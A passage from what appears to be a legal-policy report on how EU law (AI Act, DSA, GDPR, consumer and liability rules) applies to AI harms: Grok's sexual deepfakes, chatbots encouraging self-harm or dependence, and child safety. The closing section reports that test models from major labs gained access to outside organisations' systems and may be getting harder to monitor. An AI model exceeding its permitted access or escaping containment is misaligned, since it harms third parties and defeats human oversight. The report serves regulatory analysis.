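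Most of the laws cap fines at a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. These are the caps for the invented company, which has a turnover of €30 billion.

| Law | Percentage | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practices | 7% | €2.1 billion |
| AI Act, most other breaches | 3% | €900 million |
| DSA | 6% | €1.8 billion |
| GDPR, the more serious breaches | 4% | €1.2 billion |
| DMA | 10%, or 20% for repeated breaches | €3 billion, or €6 billion |
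| Competition law | 10% | €3 billion |

Adding the AI Act's highest maximum fine to the ordinary maximum fines under the other four laws gives €11.1 billion, or 37% of turnover. A company is unlikely to pay anything close to this for one feature. The DMA applies only to gatekeepers and Article 102 only to dominant companies, and using a person's depression to prolong a conversation does not in itself break either law. Without those two laws, the total falls to €5.1 billion.

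Even that figure is based on three maximum fines. Authorities set fines according to the seriousness and duration of a breach, and usually stay far below the ceiling. For example, the Garante's annulled fine on OpenAI was 1.58% of turnover, against a ceiling of 4%.

An authority may also decide not to fine. In September 2026 the EDPB adopted a method for making that decision and consulted the public on it until 13 November. Under this method, a data protection authority first checks that the law allows a fine for the breach, that the company is responsible for it, and that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It then weighs aggravating and mitigating factors. A minor breach generally leads to a reprimand at most, while any other breach carries a strong presumption in favour of a fine. Finally, the authority considers whether a fine would be effective, proportionate and dissuasive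 in the particular case.

Recital 32 of the amendment to the AI Act may reduce the total further. Under it, authorities enforcing the AI Act and the DSA should take into account any final fine on the same provider for the same conduct, including one under another EU or national law. For example, if the DPC's fine of €150 million has become final and the AI Office considers €400 million appropriate for the conduct as a whole, the Office could impose €250 million. The company would then pay €400 million in total, or 1.3% of its turnover. However, the recital has no formula and does not require the Office to deduct the earlier fine euro for euro.

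If the DPC's fine were still under appeal, the recital would not require the AI Office to count it. Waiting for the appeal to end would make the total easier to calculate, but the Office's power to fine expires five years after the breach ends. The Commission still has to specify which events interrupt that period.

The AI Office's daily penalties are separate from these ceilings. At the maximum of 5% of average daily turnover, the invented company would owe about €4.1 million a day. If it refused to hand over the internal test for thirty days, it could owe about €123 million, even if no one had yet decided whether the assistant broke the law.

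The company would also have to challenge the fines in different courts. The EU courts review the Commission's decisions under the AI Act and the DSA, and can cancel, reduce or increase the fines. An appeal against the DPC's fine would go to the Irish courts, which could ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the law but would decide the amount themselves.

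## Grok: a case in which many authorities had power

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could give Grok a photo of a real person and tell it in a few words to undress them. Grok has its own account on X, so many of the results appeared there in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images of women and children in a matter of days (LexisNexis, 2026). In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) cites the Center's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. Neither number is an official count.

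Several authorities had grounds to act. The Commission already supervised X under the DSA, the photos were personal data, and sexual images of children are a crime throughout the EU.

### Who acted, and what came of it

| Date | Who acted | Law | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Commission | DSA | Asked X for information about Grok, including antisemitic content from mid-2025 |
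| 2 January 2026 | Paris prosecutor | French criminal law | Widened an existing investigation of X to cover Grok's sexual deepfakes |
| January 2026 | X | None (its own decision) | Limited image editing in public replies to paying users and added safeguards against undressing real people |
| 26 January 2026 | Commission | DSA | Opened formal proceedings; no preliminary findings or decision announced |
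| 3 February 2026 | Paris prosecutor | French criminal law | Searched X's Paris offices and summoned its owner, Elon Musk |
| 16 February 2026 | Irish DPC | GDPR | Opened an inquiry; no decision known |
| May 2026 | Paris prosecutor | French criminal law | Asked judges to place Musk and others under formal investigation; no later step known |
| 2 December 2026 | EU legislators' new ban took effect | AI Act | The AI Office can now enforce it against Grok |

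The September request mentioned by IT-Online shows that the Commission was asking about Grok more than three months before the scandal. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the January proceedings concern whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. The Commission is also investigating whether X sent it a special risk assessment before launching Grok's functions. Separately, it extended its 2023 proceedings against X to cover the company's plan to let a Grok-based system recommend posts.

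*EC probes Grok, X* (Mann, 2026) reports that national authorities lost their DSA powers over the suspected infringements when the Commission opened the case. This changed little, because only the Commission can enforce the strictest duties of very large platforms anyway. Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán takes part in the investigation, and the proceedings do not restrict data protection authorities or prosecutors.

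The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) is investigating both the creation and publication of the images. It is examining whether X's Irish company had a legal ground for using people's data, built data protection into the design and carried out an impact assessment. The DPC had been in contact with the company since the first media reports. It is unclear why it opened an ordinary inquiry instead of going to court, as it did in 2024 over Grok's training, although X had already restricted the function when the inquiry opened.

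French prosecutors acted first. Two members of parliament contacted them on 2 January, and the prosecutor's office confirmed that it was investigating the deepfakes, according to Durand, Herrero and Marzolf's *France* (2026). A month later, prosecutors raided X's offices (Associated Press, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*, 2026). Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, did not attend interviews in April, but the authorities said this would not hinder the investigation (Euronews, 2026).

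In May the prosecutors asked investigating judges to place both of them and three companies under formal investigation, with a warrant if necessary. Tech Policy Press' *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* reproduces the request. Under French law, a formal investigation can end without a trial. The Daily Herald's *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X* lists suspected offences including complicity in possessing and distributing child sexual abuse images, unlawful collection of personal data and denial of crimes against humanity. Criminal law lets the prosecutors pursue managers personally, which the Commission cannot do under the DSA.

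X changed Grok before any EU authority had reached a decision. It first limited image editing in public replies to paying users, but anyone could still generate images in the Grok chat inside X, according to TechYes' *X grok sexualized deepfakes eu investigation* (2026). A paywall reduces the number of people who can misuse a function and makes them easier to identify, but a paying user can still request the same image. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) noted that by 26 January X had also added safeguards against the digital "stripping" of real people. The changes coincided with public outrage, the French investigation and regulators' questions, so they cannot be credited to any one of these.

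### The earlier fine

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, just before the scandal. According to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*, the fine was for a deceptive system of blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising repository and blocking researchers' access to public data. None of these grounds concerned Grok, but researchers with good access to public posts might have noticed the images earlier.

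Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that on 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted measures X had proposed to remedy the breaches. X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in September the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge, and that the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine.

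The Commission took two years to reach that decision, on breaches that officials could largely verify by looking at the website. In the Grok case, they must show that X assessed its risks badly or took inadequate measures, which is harder, though X's risk reports may help.

### Three risk reports without Grok

X has published three annual risk reports under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentions or assesses Grok. The omission is more serious in the later reports, because the first was due in 2023 and, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), X has used Grok in various ways since 2024. Even if X launched image editing between two annual reports, the DSA required it to assess a function with a critical impact on its risks before release.

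A platform could defend such an omission by treating the assistant as a separate product from another company in its group. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, which comes in three variants. She concluded that Grok is either part of X's own service or a "related system" under Article 34 of the DSA, and that X should have assessed it in either case. She also wants the Commission to use the case to set clear limits, so that platforms cannot choose which integrated services to leave out.

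Her argument is much stronger for Grok than the similar argument about ChatGPT's chat function. Grok answers under X posts, and X distributes the answers like any other post. The chat inside X is less public, but users can reach it from the same app and share what it makes. The separate Grok app is the hardest to include, because people can use it without visiting X.

X would have had to assess the risks from the images even without this argument, because Article 34 also covers risks that stem from how people use a platform, and users were spreading illegal images on X. The dispute over related systems matters more for images that users never post and for the separate app.

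Vergnolle also criticises what X did include. X discussed the protection of minors mostly as a matter of age checks and access to the platform. In one report it called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a "low risk item". She cites a press report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the assistant had tens of millions of users.

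The Commission has already acted against companies whose assessments were inadequate. It fined Temu for relying on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service, and it told Meta that its assessment of children under 13 was "incomplete and arbitrary", according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026). X should be in a worse position than either company if it did not assess its assistant at all, though it may have given the Commission a separate assessment that has not been published.

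### The ban on "nudification"

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, or realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

An app that exists to undress people clearly falls under the ban. A general assistant has other purposes, so its provider breaks the ban only if both of these conditions are met:

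1. **Foreseeable output.** The system's design, training or functions make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, and users do not need to modify the system significantly to obtain it.
2. **Inadequate safeguards.** The provider lacks reasonable and adequate measures to reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

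Grok would have met the first condition in January 2026, since users needed only a photo and a short instruction. Whether it meets the second now depends on how well X's safeguards work. The preamble to the July amendment lists possible measures, including cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. These measures should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A company that runs an assistant on its own servers, as Grok's does, may also have to track and report misuse.

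The ban therefore doesn't make a provider liable for every image that gets through. If one user in a million finds an elaborate prompt that works once, the result is hardly reproducible, but the provider has to respond if the prompt spreads on a forum and works every time. The law leaves cases in between open to dispute, such as a trick that succeeds once in fifty attempts.

The definition of intimate material is also narrow. The European Union excluded realistic partial nudity in which no intimate parts are visible, so the new rule would not normally cover a picture of a colleague in a bikini. Images of children fall under a separate definition in a 2011 directive. The Center estimated that there were three million "sexualised" images, a broader category, and the ban would probably not cover some of them. The GDPR and the DSA still matter for those images, and the DPC's inquiry explicitly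 covers sexualised images.

People who use a system to make banned material can also break the rule, but only if they are deployers, and private users are not. Criminal law is therefore more likely to work against someone who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo for amusement.

Only the AI Office can enforce the ban against Grok's provider, because Grok on X meets both tests in Article 75. Breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). SpaceX is X's parent company, so the AI Office could argue that the whole group's turnover counts.

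Officials who started with X's DSA risk reports, as the preamble to the amendment recommends, would have learned nothing about Grok. It may be quicker for the AI Office to test Grok directly, for instance with a photo of an official who has consented. The Office would then not need X's agreement to use material from the DSA case.

### A missing rule or slow enforcement?

Supporters of the ban can point out that in January 2026 the Commission had no direct means of acting against Grok as an AI system. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* explains that the Commission relied on the DSA because X had integrated Grok into its platform. The Commission also could not yet use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. An EU directive from 2024 requires member states to criminalise making and publishing sexual deepfakes without consent, but they have until June 2027 to implement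 it. The rules therefore had a gap, especially for stand-alone tools, because the DSA offered much less against an app that only undresses people and shows the result to its user.

Vergnolle asks instead whether Europe needs more AI rules or needs to enforce the ones it has. For Grok on X, the evidence supports enforcing existing rules. X already had to assess the assistant, reduce the risks and have a legal ground for using people's photos, and the Commission and the DPC were clearly responsible for enforcing those duties. The Commission could also have ordered interim measures if X had not made meaningful changes. It decided against immediate action in January because X had repeatedly adjusted its filters, heise online reports. That was a defensible reason not to issue an emergency order, but it does not explain why the Commission had published no preliminary findings more than ten months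 later.

Ten months is not unusually long for a DSA case. On 3 December 2026 the Commission published preliminary findings on scam advertisements in proceedings it had opened against Meta in April 2024 (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). But in January the Commission had promised to investigate Grok "as a matter of priority". Vergnolle notes intense US pressure to scale back DSA enforcement. It is unknown whether this pressure has slowed the Grok case, but the Meta findings show that it has not stopped the Commission from acting against American companies.

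Faster proceedings in January would not have prevented the first wave of images, because Grok made them within days. The Commission had a better opportunity earlier, because X has to send it risk assessments. In 2024 or 2025, it could have asked why a prominent new function was missing from them. It did ask about Grok in September 2025, but then took no public measure before the scandal.

The problem with Grok on X is therefore mainly a gap in enforcement. The ban would still have helped, because it is easier to test whether an assistant undresses people in images than to prove that a company assessed its risks badly. The ban also covers the separate Grok app and images that users keep to themselves.

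The smaller tools show a competence gap too, because national authorities normally supervise them. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Belgium intends to give its telecoms regulator the main role, but its parliament has not scheduled a vote on the necessary law. Until that regulator is formally appointed, a Belgian who finds her photo on a nudification site can still go to the police or the data protection authority. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, though one day is too short to judge enforcement.

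## A first test: self-harm, dependence and children in private conversations

Outsiders could estimate how many images Grok made because many appeared on X. They cannot do the same for private conversations, which only the user and the company see. Suppose an assistant encourages a depressed man to hurt himself, makes a lonely widow depend on it, or talks to a thirteen-year-old girl every night as her closest friend. If the assistant is ChatGPT, the AI Office, the Commission's DSA officials and the Irish DPC may all have powers. If it is the companion app, the national AI authorities of twenty countries and the data protection authority in Lisbon may have them instead. The authorities' powers differ for the man, the widow and the girl.

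### How common the problem is

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same percentage for users who showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so each estimate comes to about 1.2 million people a week. At that rate, every 10 million weekly users in the EU would include 15,000 people in each group.

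These figures show how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed, and it may have helped some of them. OpenAI used its own definitions and software, and acknowledged that such rare conversations are hard to measure. It tested an updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm, and its automated graders approved 91% of the results, compared with 77% for the previous version. Because OpenAI chose hard cases, the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in everyday use. OpenAI has since released newer models.

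There is less evidence on dependence. In a 2025 trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks, with text or voice and the topics assigned at random. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness, more dependence on the chatbot and less contact with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have used it more.

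The findings in the *Youth AI Privacy Act*, a US Senate bill, give some idea of how widely young Americans use chatbots. In 2025 about two thirds of teenagers reported using them, and about a quarter used them daily. A third had chosen a companion chatbot over a person for a serious conversation. The bill's sponsors were making a case for regulation, and the figures measure use rather than harm.

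The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found that documented cases of emotional harm generally involved people who turned to chatbots for intimacy, romance or mental health support. It concluded that separate policies for "AI companions" and for general chatbots used as companions were unnecessary, because the risks come from the same technology and design features. EU law treats them differently, mostly depending on the provider's size and whether it made its own model. Two widows could therefore have almost identical conversations, one with ChatGPT and the other with the companion app, but have different protection.

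### The AI Act's two bans

Two bans in Article 5 of the AI Act could apply, and both require significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. Under the ban on manipulation, an authority must also show that a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique appreciably impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision and so led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does not require such a technique, but it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans can apply if the system has the effect of distorting behaviour, even if the company did not intend it.

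The girl has the strongest case, because the ban explicitly mentions age. If the assistant tells her it will be sad when she leaves, and she stays up until three every night and stops seeing her friends, an authority could argue that the assistant exploits her immaturity. A few late nights would hardly be significant harm, but a lasting depression probably would be.

The widow's case is harder because grief and loneliness are not on the list of vulnerabilities, although a lasting depression might count as a disability. Without a disability, the authority needs to find a manipulative technique. It could find one if the firm had instructed the model to act hurt whenever a user says goodbye. If the model acquired this habit in training, the firm could argue that nobody manipulated her on purpose. Roeingh (2026) notes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that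 training can make language models consistently empathic and agreeable.

The man's case involves the most serious harm but is the hardest to fit under Article 5's bans. Suppose he says he wants to hurt himself and the assistant agrees that he should, after a long conversation in which its safety filters have become less reliable. Article 5 does not ban unsafe replies as such, and although his depression may be a disability, the assistant has not obviously exploited it or used a manipulative technique.

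Roeingh concludes that the AI Act's drafters did not have relationships with conversational AI in mind. The European consumer organisation BEUC seems to agree, since a chapter heading in its *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) refers to the Act's "feeble safeguards" on manipulation and dependence. But there is a good argument that the bans reach further. The Act's preamble includes harms that accumulate over time, and the provider need not have intended them. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans also give a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent as an example of potentially significant harm. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they would help the widow. They would help the man much less if the assistant encouraged him only once.

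These cases are hard to prove because the conversations are private, but officials could open an account in the name of an invented thirteen-year-old and talk to the assistant for several weeks. They could also demand the company's instructions to the model and its own research on how long users stay. The AI Act Advisory Forum, a group of outside experts and interest groups that advises the Commission, met on 16 November 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it discussed AI companions only as one possible subject for future work.

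The Act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out companionship and emotional support. The companion app's maker will therefore not have to assess the risks before release, even after the high-risk rules start to apply, unless the app infers emotions from the user's voice. OpenAI has to assess its models for large-scale risks, but not ChatGPT as a product.

### The DSA: well-being in one product but not the other

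The two products differ most under the DSA. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to minors and to people's mental and physical well-being. Vermeulen and Lemoine list both kinds of risk among the areas where looking at the design of the whole model will matter most.

The Commission seems to take this duty to cover more than illegal content, judging by its case against TikTok. In February 2026 it took the preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the risks of infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations (Verfassungsblog, 2026). These features can lead to compulsive use even if every video is harmless. The Commission could make the same argument about an assistant that remembers the widow's grief, is always available and never ends a conversation itself. In its reply to Parliament on the protection of minors, the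 Commission confirmed that it may use its enforcement powers if a company's risk assessment is not diligent (European Commission, 2026).

It is still unsettled whether ChatGPT's designation covers a late-night conversation about grief that involves no search. If the EU courts decide that it does not, the DSA will have a gap there. The man in that conversation would probably still have some protection, because the filter that should have stopped the reply also works in search.

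The companion app is clearly at most a host, so the DSA does not require its maker to assess how the app affects its users or to meet the rules for protecting minors on platforms.

### Replika and the GDPR

In February 2023 Italy's Garante ordered Luka, the Californian company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Replika offers users a virtual friend, romantic partner or mentor. It asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and did not block them even if they said they were under age. Some of its replies were clearly unsuitable for children. The Garante was also concerned about emotionally fragile people, because Luka advertised the app as a way to improve users' mood.

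The legal grounds were narrower than these concerns. The Garante argued that Luka could not rely on a contract with children, because they lacked the legal capacity to make one. It also objected to the app's privacy information. In June 2023 it agreed to suspend the block subject to conditions, including age checks. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million because the company had lacked a proper legal ground, adequate privacy information and age checks. It found that the new age checks were still deficient, and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model.

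The case shows that an authority can act quickly on an app that endangers children. The Garante did not have to wait for a death, or prove significant harm as the AI Act's bans would require. But it did not decide how affectionate a companion app may be. Replika could have kept telling lonely adults that it loved them if Luka had reliably excluded children, explained its use of data and found a valid legal ground for processing it.

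The GDPR might do more than this. Article 5 requires the processing of personal data to be fair, and Article 9 has stricter rules for health data. If the companion app uses the widow's stored conversations to choose the message most likely to bring her back, the Lisbon authority could treat that as unfair. This would be a new but not implausible use of the rule. The Irish DPC could make the same argument about ChatGPT. The GDPR would help the man little, however, if the harmful reply did not depend on anything the assistant had stored about him.

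The Garante could act alone because Luka had no establishment in the EU. In a case against the companion firm or OpenAI, it would normally have to defer to the lead authority in Lisbon or Dublin, though it could still take temporary urgent measures.

The DMA and competition law add nothing here, because neither lets an authority set safety standards for an assistant.

### When the advice is medical

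Wrong medical advice can hurt people just as badly, without any manipulation or relationship. Suppose the man asks whether he can safely stop taking his antidepressants abruptly, and the assistant says yes. EU countries have medical device authorities that can demand clinical evidence and withdraw products. But under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. The manufacturer's statements in the label, instructions and advertising determine the intended purpose.

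Medical device authorities therefore do not normally oversee an assistant marketed for general questions, however many people ask it about their medicines. If the companion firm advertised its app as a treatment for depression, it would probably need clinical evidence and an outside assessment. If it calls the app a friend, it can offer much the same conversation without either. The rule makes sense for a notebook or a search page, which people may also use for medical purposes, but it works less well for a product that gives confident individual advice.

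A disclaimer is not decisive if the company's advertising contradicts it. Authorities could argue that a firm intends a medical purpose if it promotes its assistant with stories of patients and their diagnoses. Without such statements, medical device law leaves a gap. The DSA partly fills this gap, but only for ChatGPT, through the duty to assess risks to public health.

### Consumer law and compensation

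National consumer authorities can act against both products under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which has no size threshold. If the companion app told the widow that it missed her and would speak to her again for €9.99, an authority could consider this an unfair practice that exploits her vulnerability. But the directive protects economic decisions, so it does little for the man, who bought nothing and lost no money when the assistant encouraged him to hurt himself.

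The EU's revised Product Liability Directive sets new compensation rules for products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was negligent. Damage includes death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to mental health, so the widow could not claim for a feeling of dependence alone. Courts can order the company, which holds the assistant's technical records, to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses.

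The man's family could sue OpenAI over ChatGPT. Over the companion app, they could sue the small firm and possibly also its supplier, if the model was defective too. The supplier may be the more useful defendant, because a small firm may not have enough money to pay.

Companies have at least one serious defence. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice ruled that wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A columnist had recommended applying grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader had suffered a skin reaction. A company could argue that its assistant's advice is also only information. The family could answer that a newspaper does not compose a reply for each reader, and that the defect was in the safety filter, which is software. This is a good answer where the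 assistant encouraged self-harm, but a less certain one where it made an ordinary factual mistake about medicines.

Even a successful claim comes after the harm, and nobody is required to bring one. Courts do not monitor assistants or approve new versions, although the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to test their assistants.

### The gaps for each person

The table shows the position in December 2026, with the DSA duties that start for ChatGPT in January.

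| What happens | ChatGPT | Companion app | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man gets encouragement to hurt himself | AI Office for the model's large-scale risks; DSA officials if their powers extend to chat | No authority can require a safety assessment | Rule gap, complete for the app and partial for ChatGPT |
| The widow becomes dependent | As above; also AI Office if there was manipulation, and the DPC for use of her data | National AI authority if there was manipulation; Lisbon authority for use of her data | Partly a rule gap, partly enforcement |
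| The girl has a companion every night | AI Office under the exploitation ban; DPC for age checks; DSA officials as above | National AI authority under the exploitation ban; Lisbon authority for age checks | Enforcement gap; also a competence gap where a country has no AI authority |
| The man gets wrong medical advice | DSA officials for risks to public health, if their powers extend to chat | No authority unless the firm claims a medical purpose | Rule gap |

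Parliament's researchers Negreiro and Anaç (2026) point out that the EU has no specific legal framework for AI companions, though the AI Act, the DSA and the GDPR may apply. Goutbeek (2026), of the think tank European Policy Centre, calls existing EU regulation insufficient and makes three proposals for the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the Commission proposed in November. A shortage of rules explains the man's case well, because better enforcement cannot make the companion firm carry out an assessment that no law requires. It explains the girl's case less well, because authorities already have rules they can use against an app that endangers children, as the Garante showed.

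### The proposals for children

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act (European Commission, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). The proposal is best known for its limits on social media, but Article 14 covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. According to Roeingh, providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards, though small firms would be exempt from the monitoring. Social networks and games could not switch on a built-in companion automatically or display it prominently to minors. Companions would be off by default for anyone under 18, according to *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026).

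These rules would cover the girl whether she used ChatGPT or the companion app. An authority would no longer have to prove that she had suffered significant harm, only that the design was likely to make minors dependent. That is still hard to judge, because a teenager may find real comfort in an assistant, and the same friendly tone may affect a ten-year-old differently from a seventeen-year-old. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 does not expressly cover model training, which may be the source of the tone.

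Under the proposal, an assistant could not reuse what a minor had said in earlier conversations, because doing so can deepen attachment and build up a store of sensitive information. But if the girl mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday, an assistant that had no memory of them on Tuesday might miss a warning sign, so Article 14 has an exception for safety. To use this exception, the company would have to keep very sensitive data about a child, and data protection authorities would have to check that it did not use the data for anything else.

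It is also unclear who would enforce the rules against a small firm. According to LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, the duties fall on very large platforms, which would have to prove to the Commission that their services are safe and submit new products to an independent auditor. The Commission would have to finish investigations within 90 days and could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Roeingh's account suggests a wider scope, since an exemption for small firms would be pointless if the duties covered only the largest services. But unless the final law clearly names a supervisor for small providers, the girl could have new rights against the companion app that no authority enforces.

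The industry association CCIA Europe objects that the proposal would duplicate existing law and that age checks would create an attractive target for criminals. The objection to age checks is serious, because companies would have to collect data on every child and parent to enforce age limits. The objection about duplication is weaker for companions, because no existing law clearly requires a small provider to assess the risk of dependence.

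Parliament had asked for a stricter rule on access. In a non-binding resolution of November 2025, it called for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, or 13 with parental consent (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). The KIDS Act needs the support of both Parliament and the member states to become law (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

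### The proposals for adults

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would also protect the widow. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation and, for the first time, let the Commission itself investigate and fine companies for certain widespread breaches of these rules, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). The maximum fine would be 6% of worldwide turnover. Fernandes and Palumbo point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that it and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

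Article 17 treats certain interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, alongside autoplay and endless scrolling. Its main remedy is to let users turn these features off. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that this leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies deliberately design and test. The Commission considered switching such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that people opt in to such features.

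The criticism is particularly strong for an assistant. To use the switch, the widow would have to recognise that she is dependent and then turn off the behaviour that comforts her. People who just find a companion too chatty could use it, but they need the protection least. The best defence of the Commission's choice is that many adults enjoy such companions without harm and can decide for themselves.

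Other parts of the proposal might help her more. Article 10 would prohibit all traders, not only the platforms covered by the DSA, from designing interfaces that are likely to manipulate consumers. The definition of vulnerability would also include a "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a person's judgment. Bereavement could qualify, although it is not among the vulnerabilities in the AI Act's ban. Domínguez de Olazábal wants legislators to clarify whether an off switch would protect a company from a claim under Article 10. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, also see open questions about the proposal's scope and coherence.

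Parliament and the Council had not taken positions when the Commission published the text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the regulation enters into force. They would still focus on commercial practices, so they would do little for the man, whose assistant gave a dangerous reply without trying to sell him anything or keep him talking.

The campaign group CCDH (2026) has a proposal that comes closer to his case. It wants legislators to use the 2027 review to add "online chatbots" to the DSA as a separate category, alongside platforms and search engines. This would settle whether the DSA covers conversations without a search, and OpenAI would have to assess the risk of self-harm in all of ChatGPT. The companion app would probably still be too small for the strictest duties unless legislators also lowered the threshold of 45 million users.

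## A second test: assistants that act on other people's systems

An unsafe conversation mostly hurts the person having it. An agent, meaning an assistant that carries out tasks in other software, can also hurt people who have never used it. It may send a firm's customer list to a stranger, or enter a computer system without the owner's permission. This can happen while a customer is using the finished product, or before release, during the developer's tests, when there is no customer and arguably no product for the law to regulate.

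### The AI Office's first requests

According to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing gained access to outside organisations' systems during 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their incidents by the end of July, just before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on models. On 31 July, Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

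The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. They fell into two groups, which news reports often merged. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described both groups in an interview with Henning, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

One group of requests, on safety and security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Office asked how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Not every developer received these questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. The other group, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their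 training data or had not answered informal questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, the documents were titled "Simple request for information" (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A company may decline a simple request about a product, but the rules for models are stricter. Henning writes that developers must answer a formal request. If one does not, the Commission can send a second request, and failing to answer that can lead to a fine. This may be why *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026) describes the requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as binding.

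OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found them insufficient and formally asked about the incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It asked, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. By late November, it also wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, Uuk writes. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

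### Whether the AI Act applies before release

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) links the inquiry to the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing at all. To fine either company, the Commission would have to establish four things:

1. The Act's duties for models begin before release, or the company had already released the model it was testing.
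2. The Act's exemption for research and testing does not protect the company.
3. The company neglected a duty, since an accident alone is not a breach.
4. The power to fine, which began on 2 August 2026, extends to what the company did.

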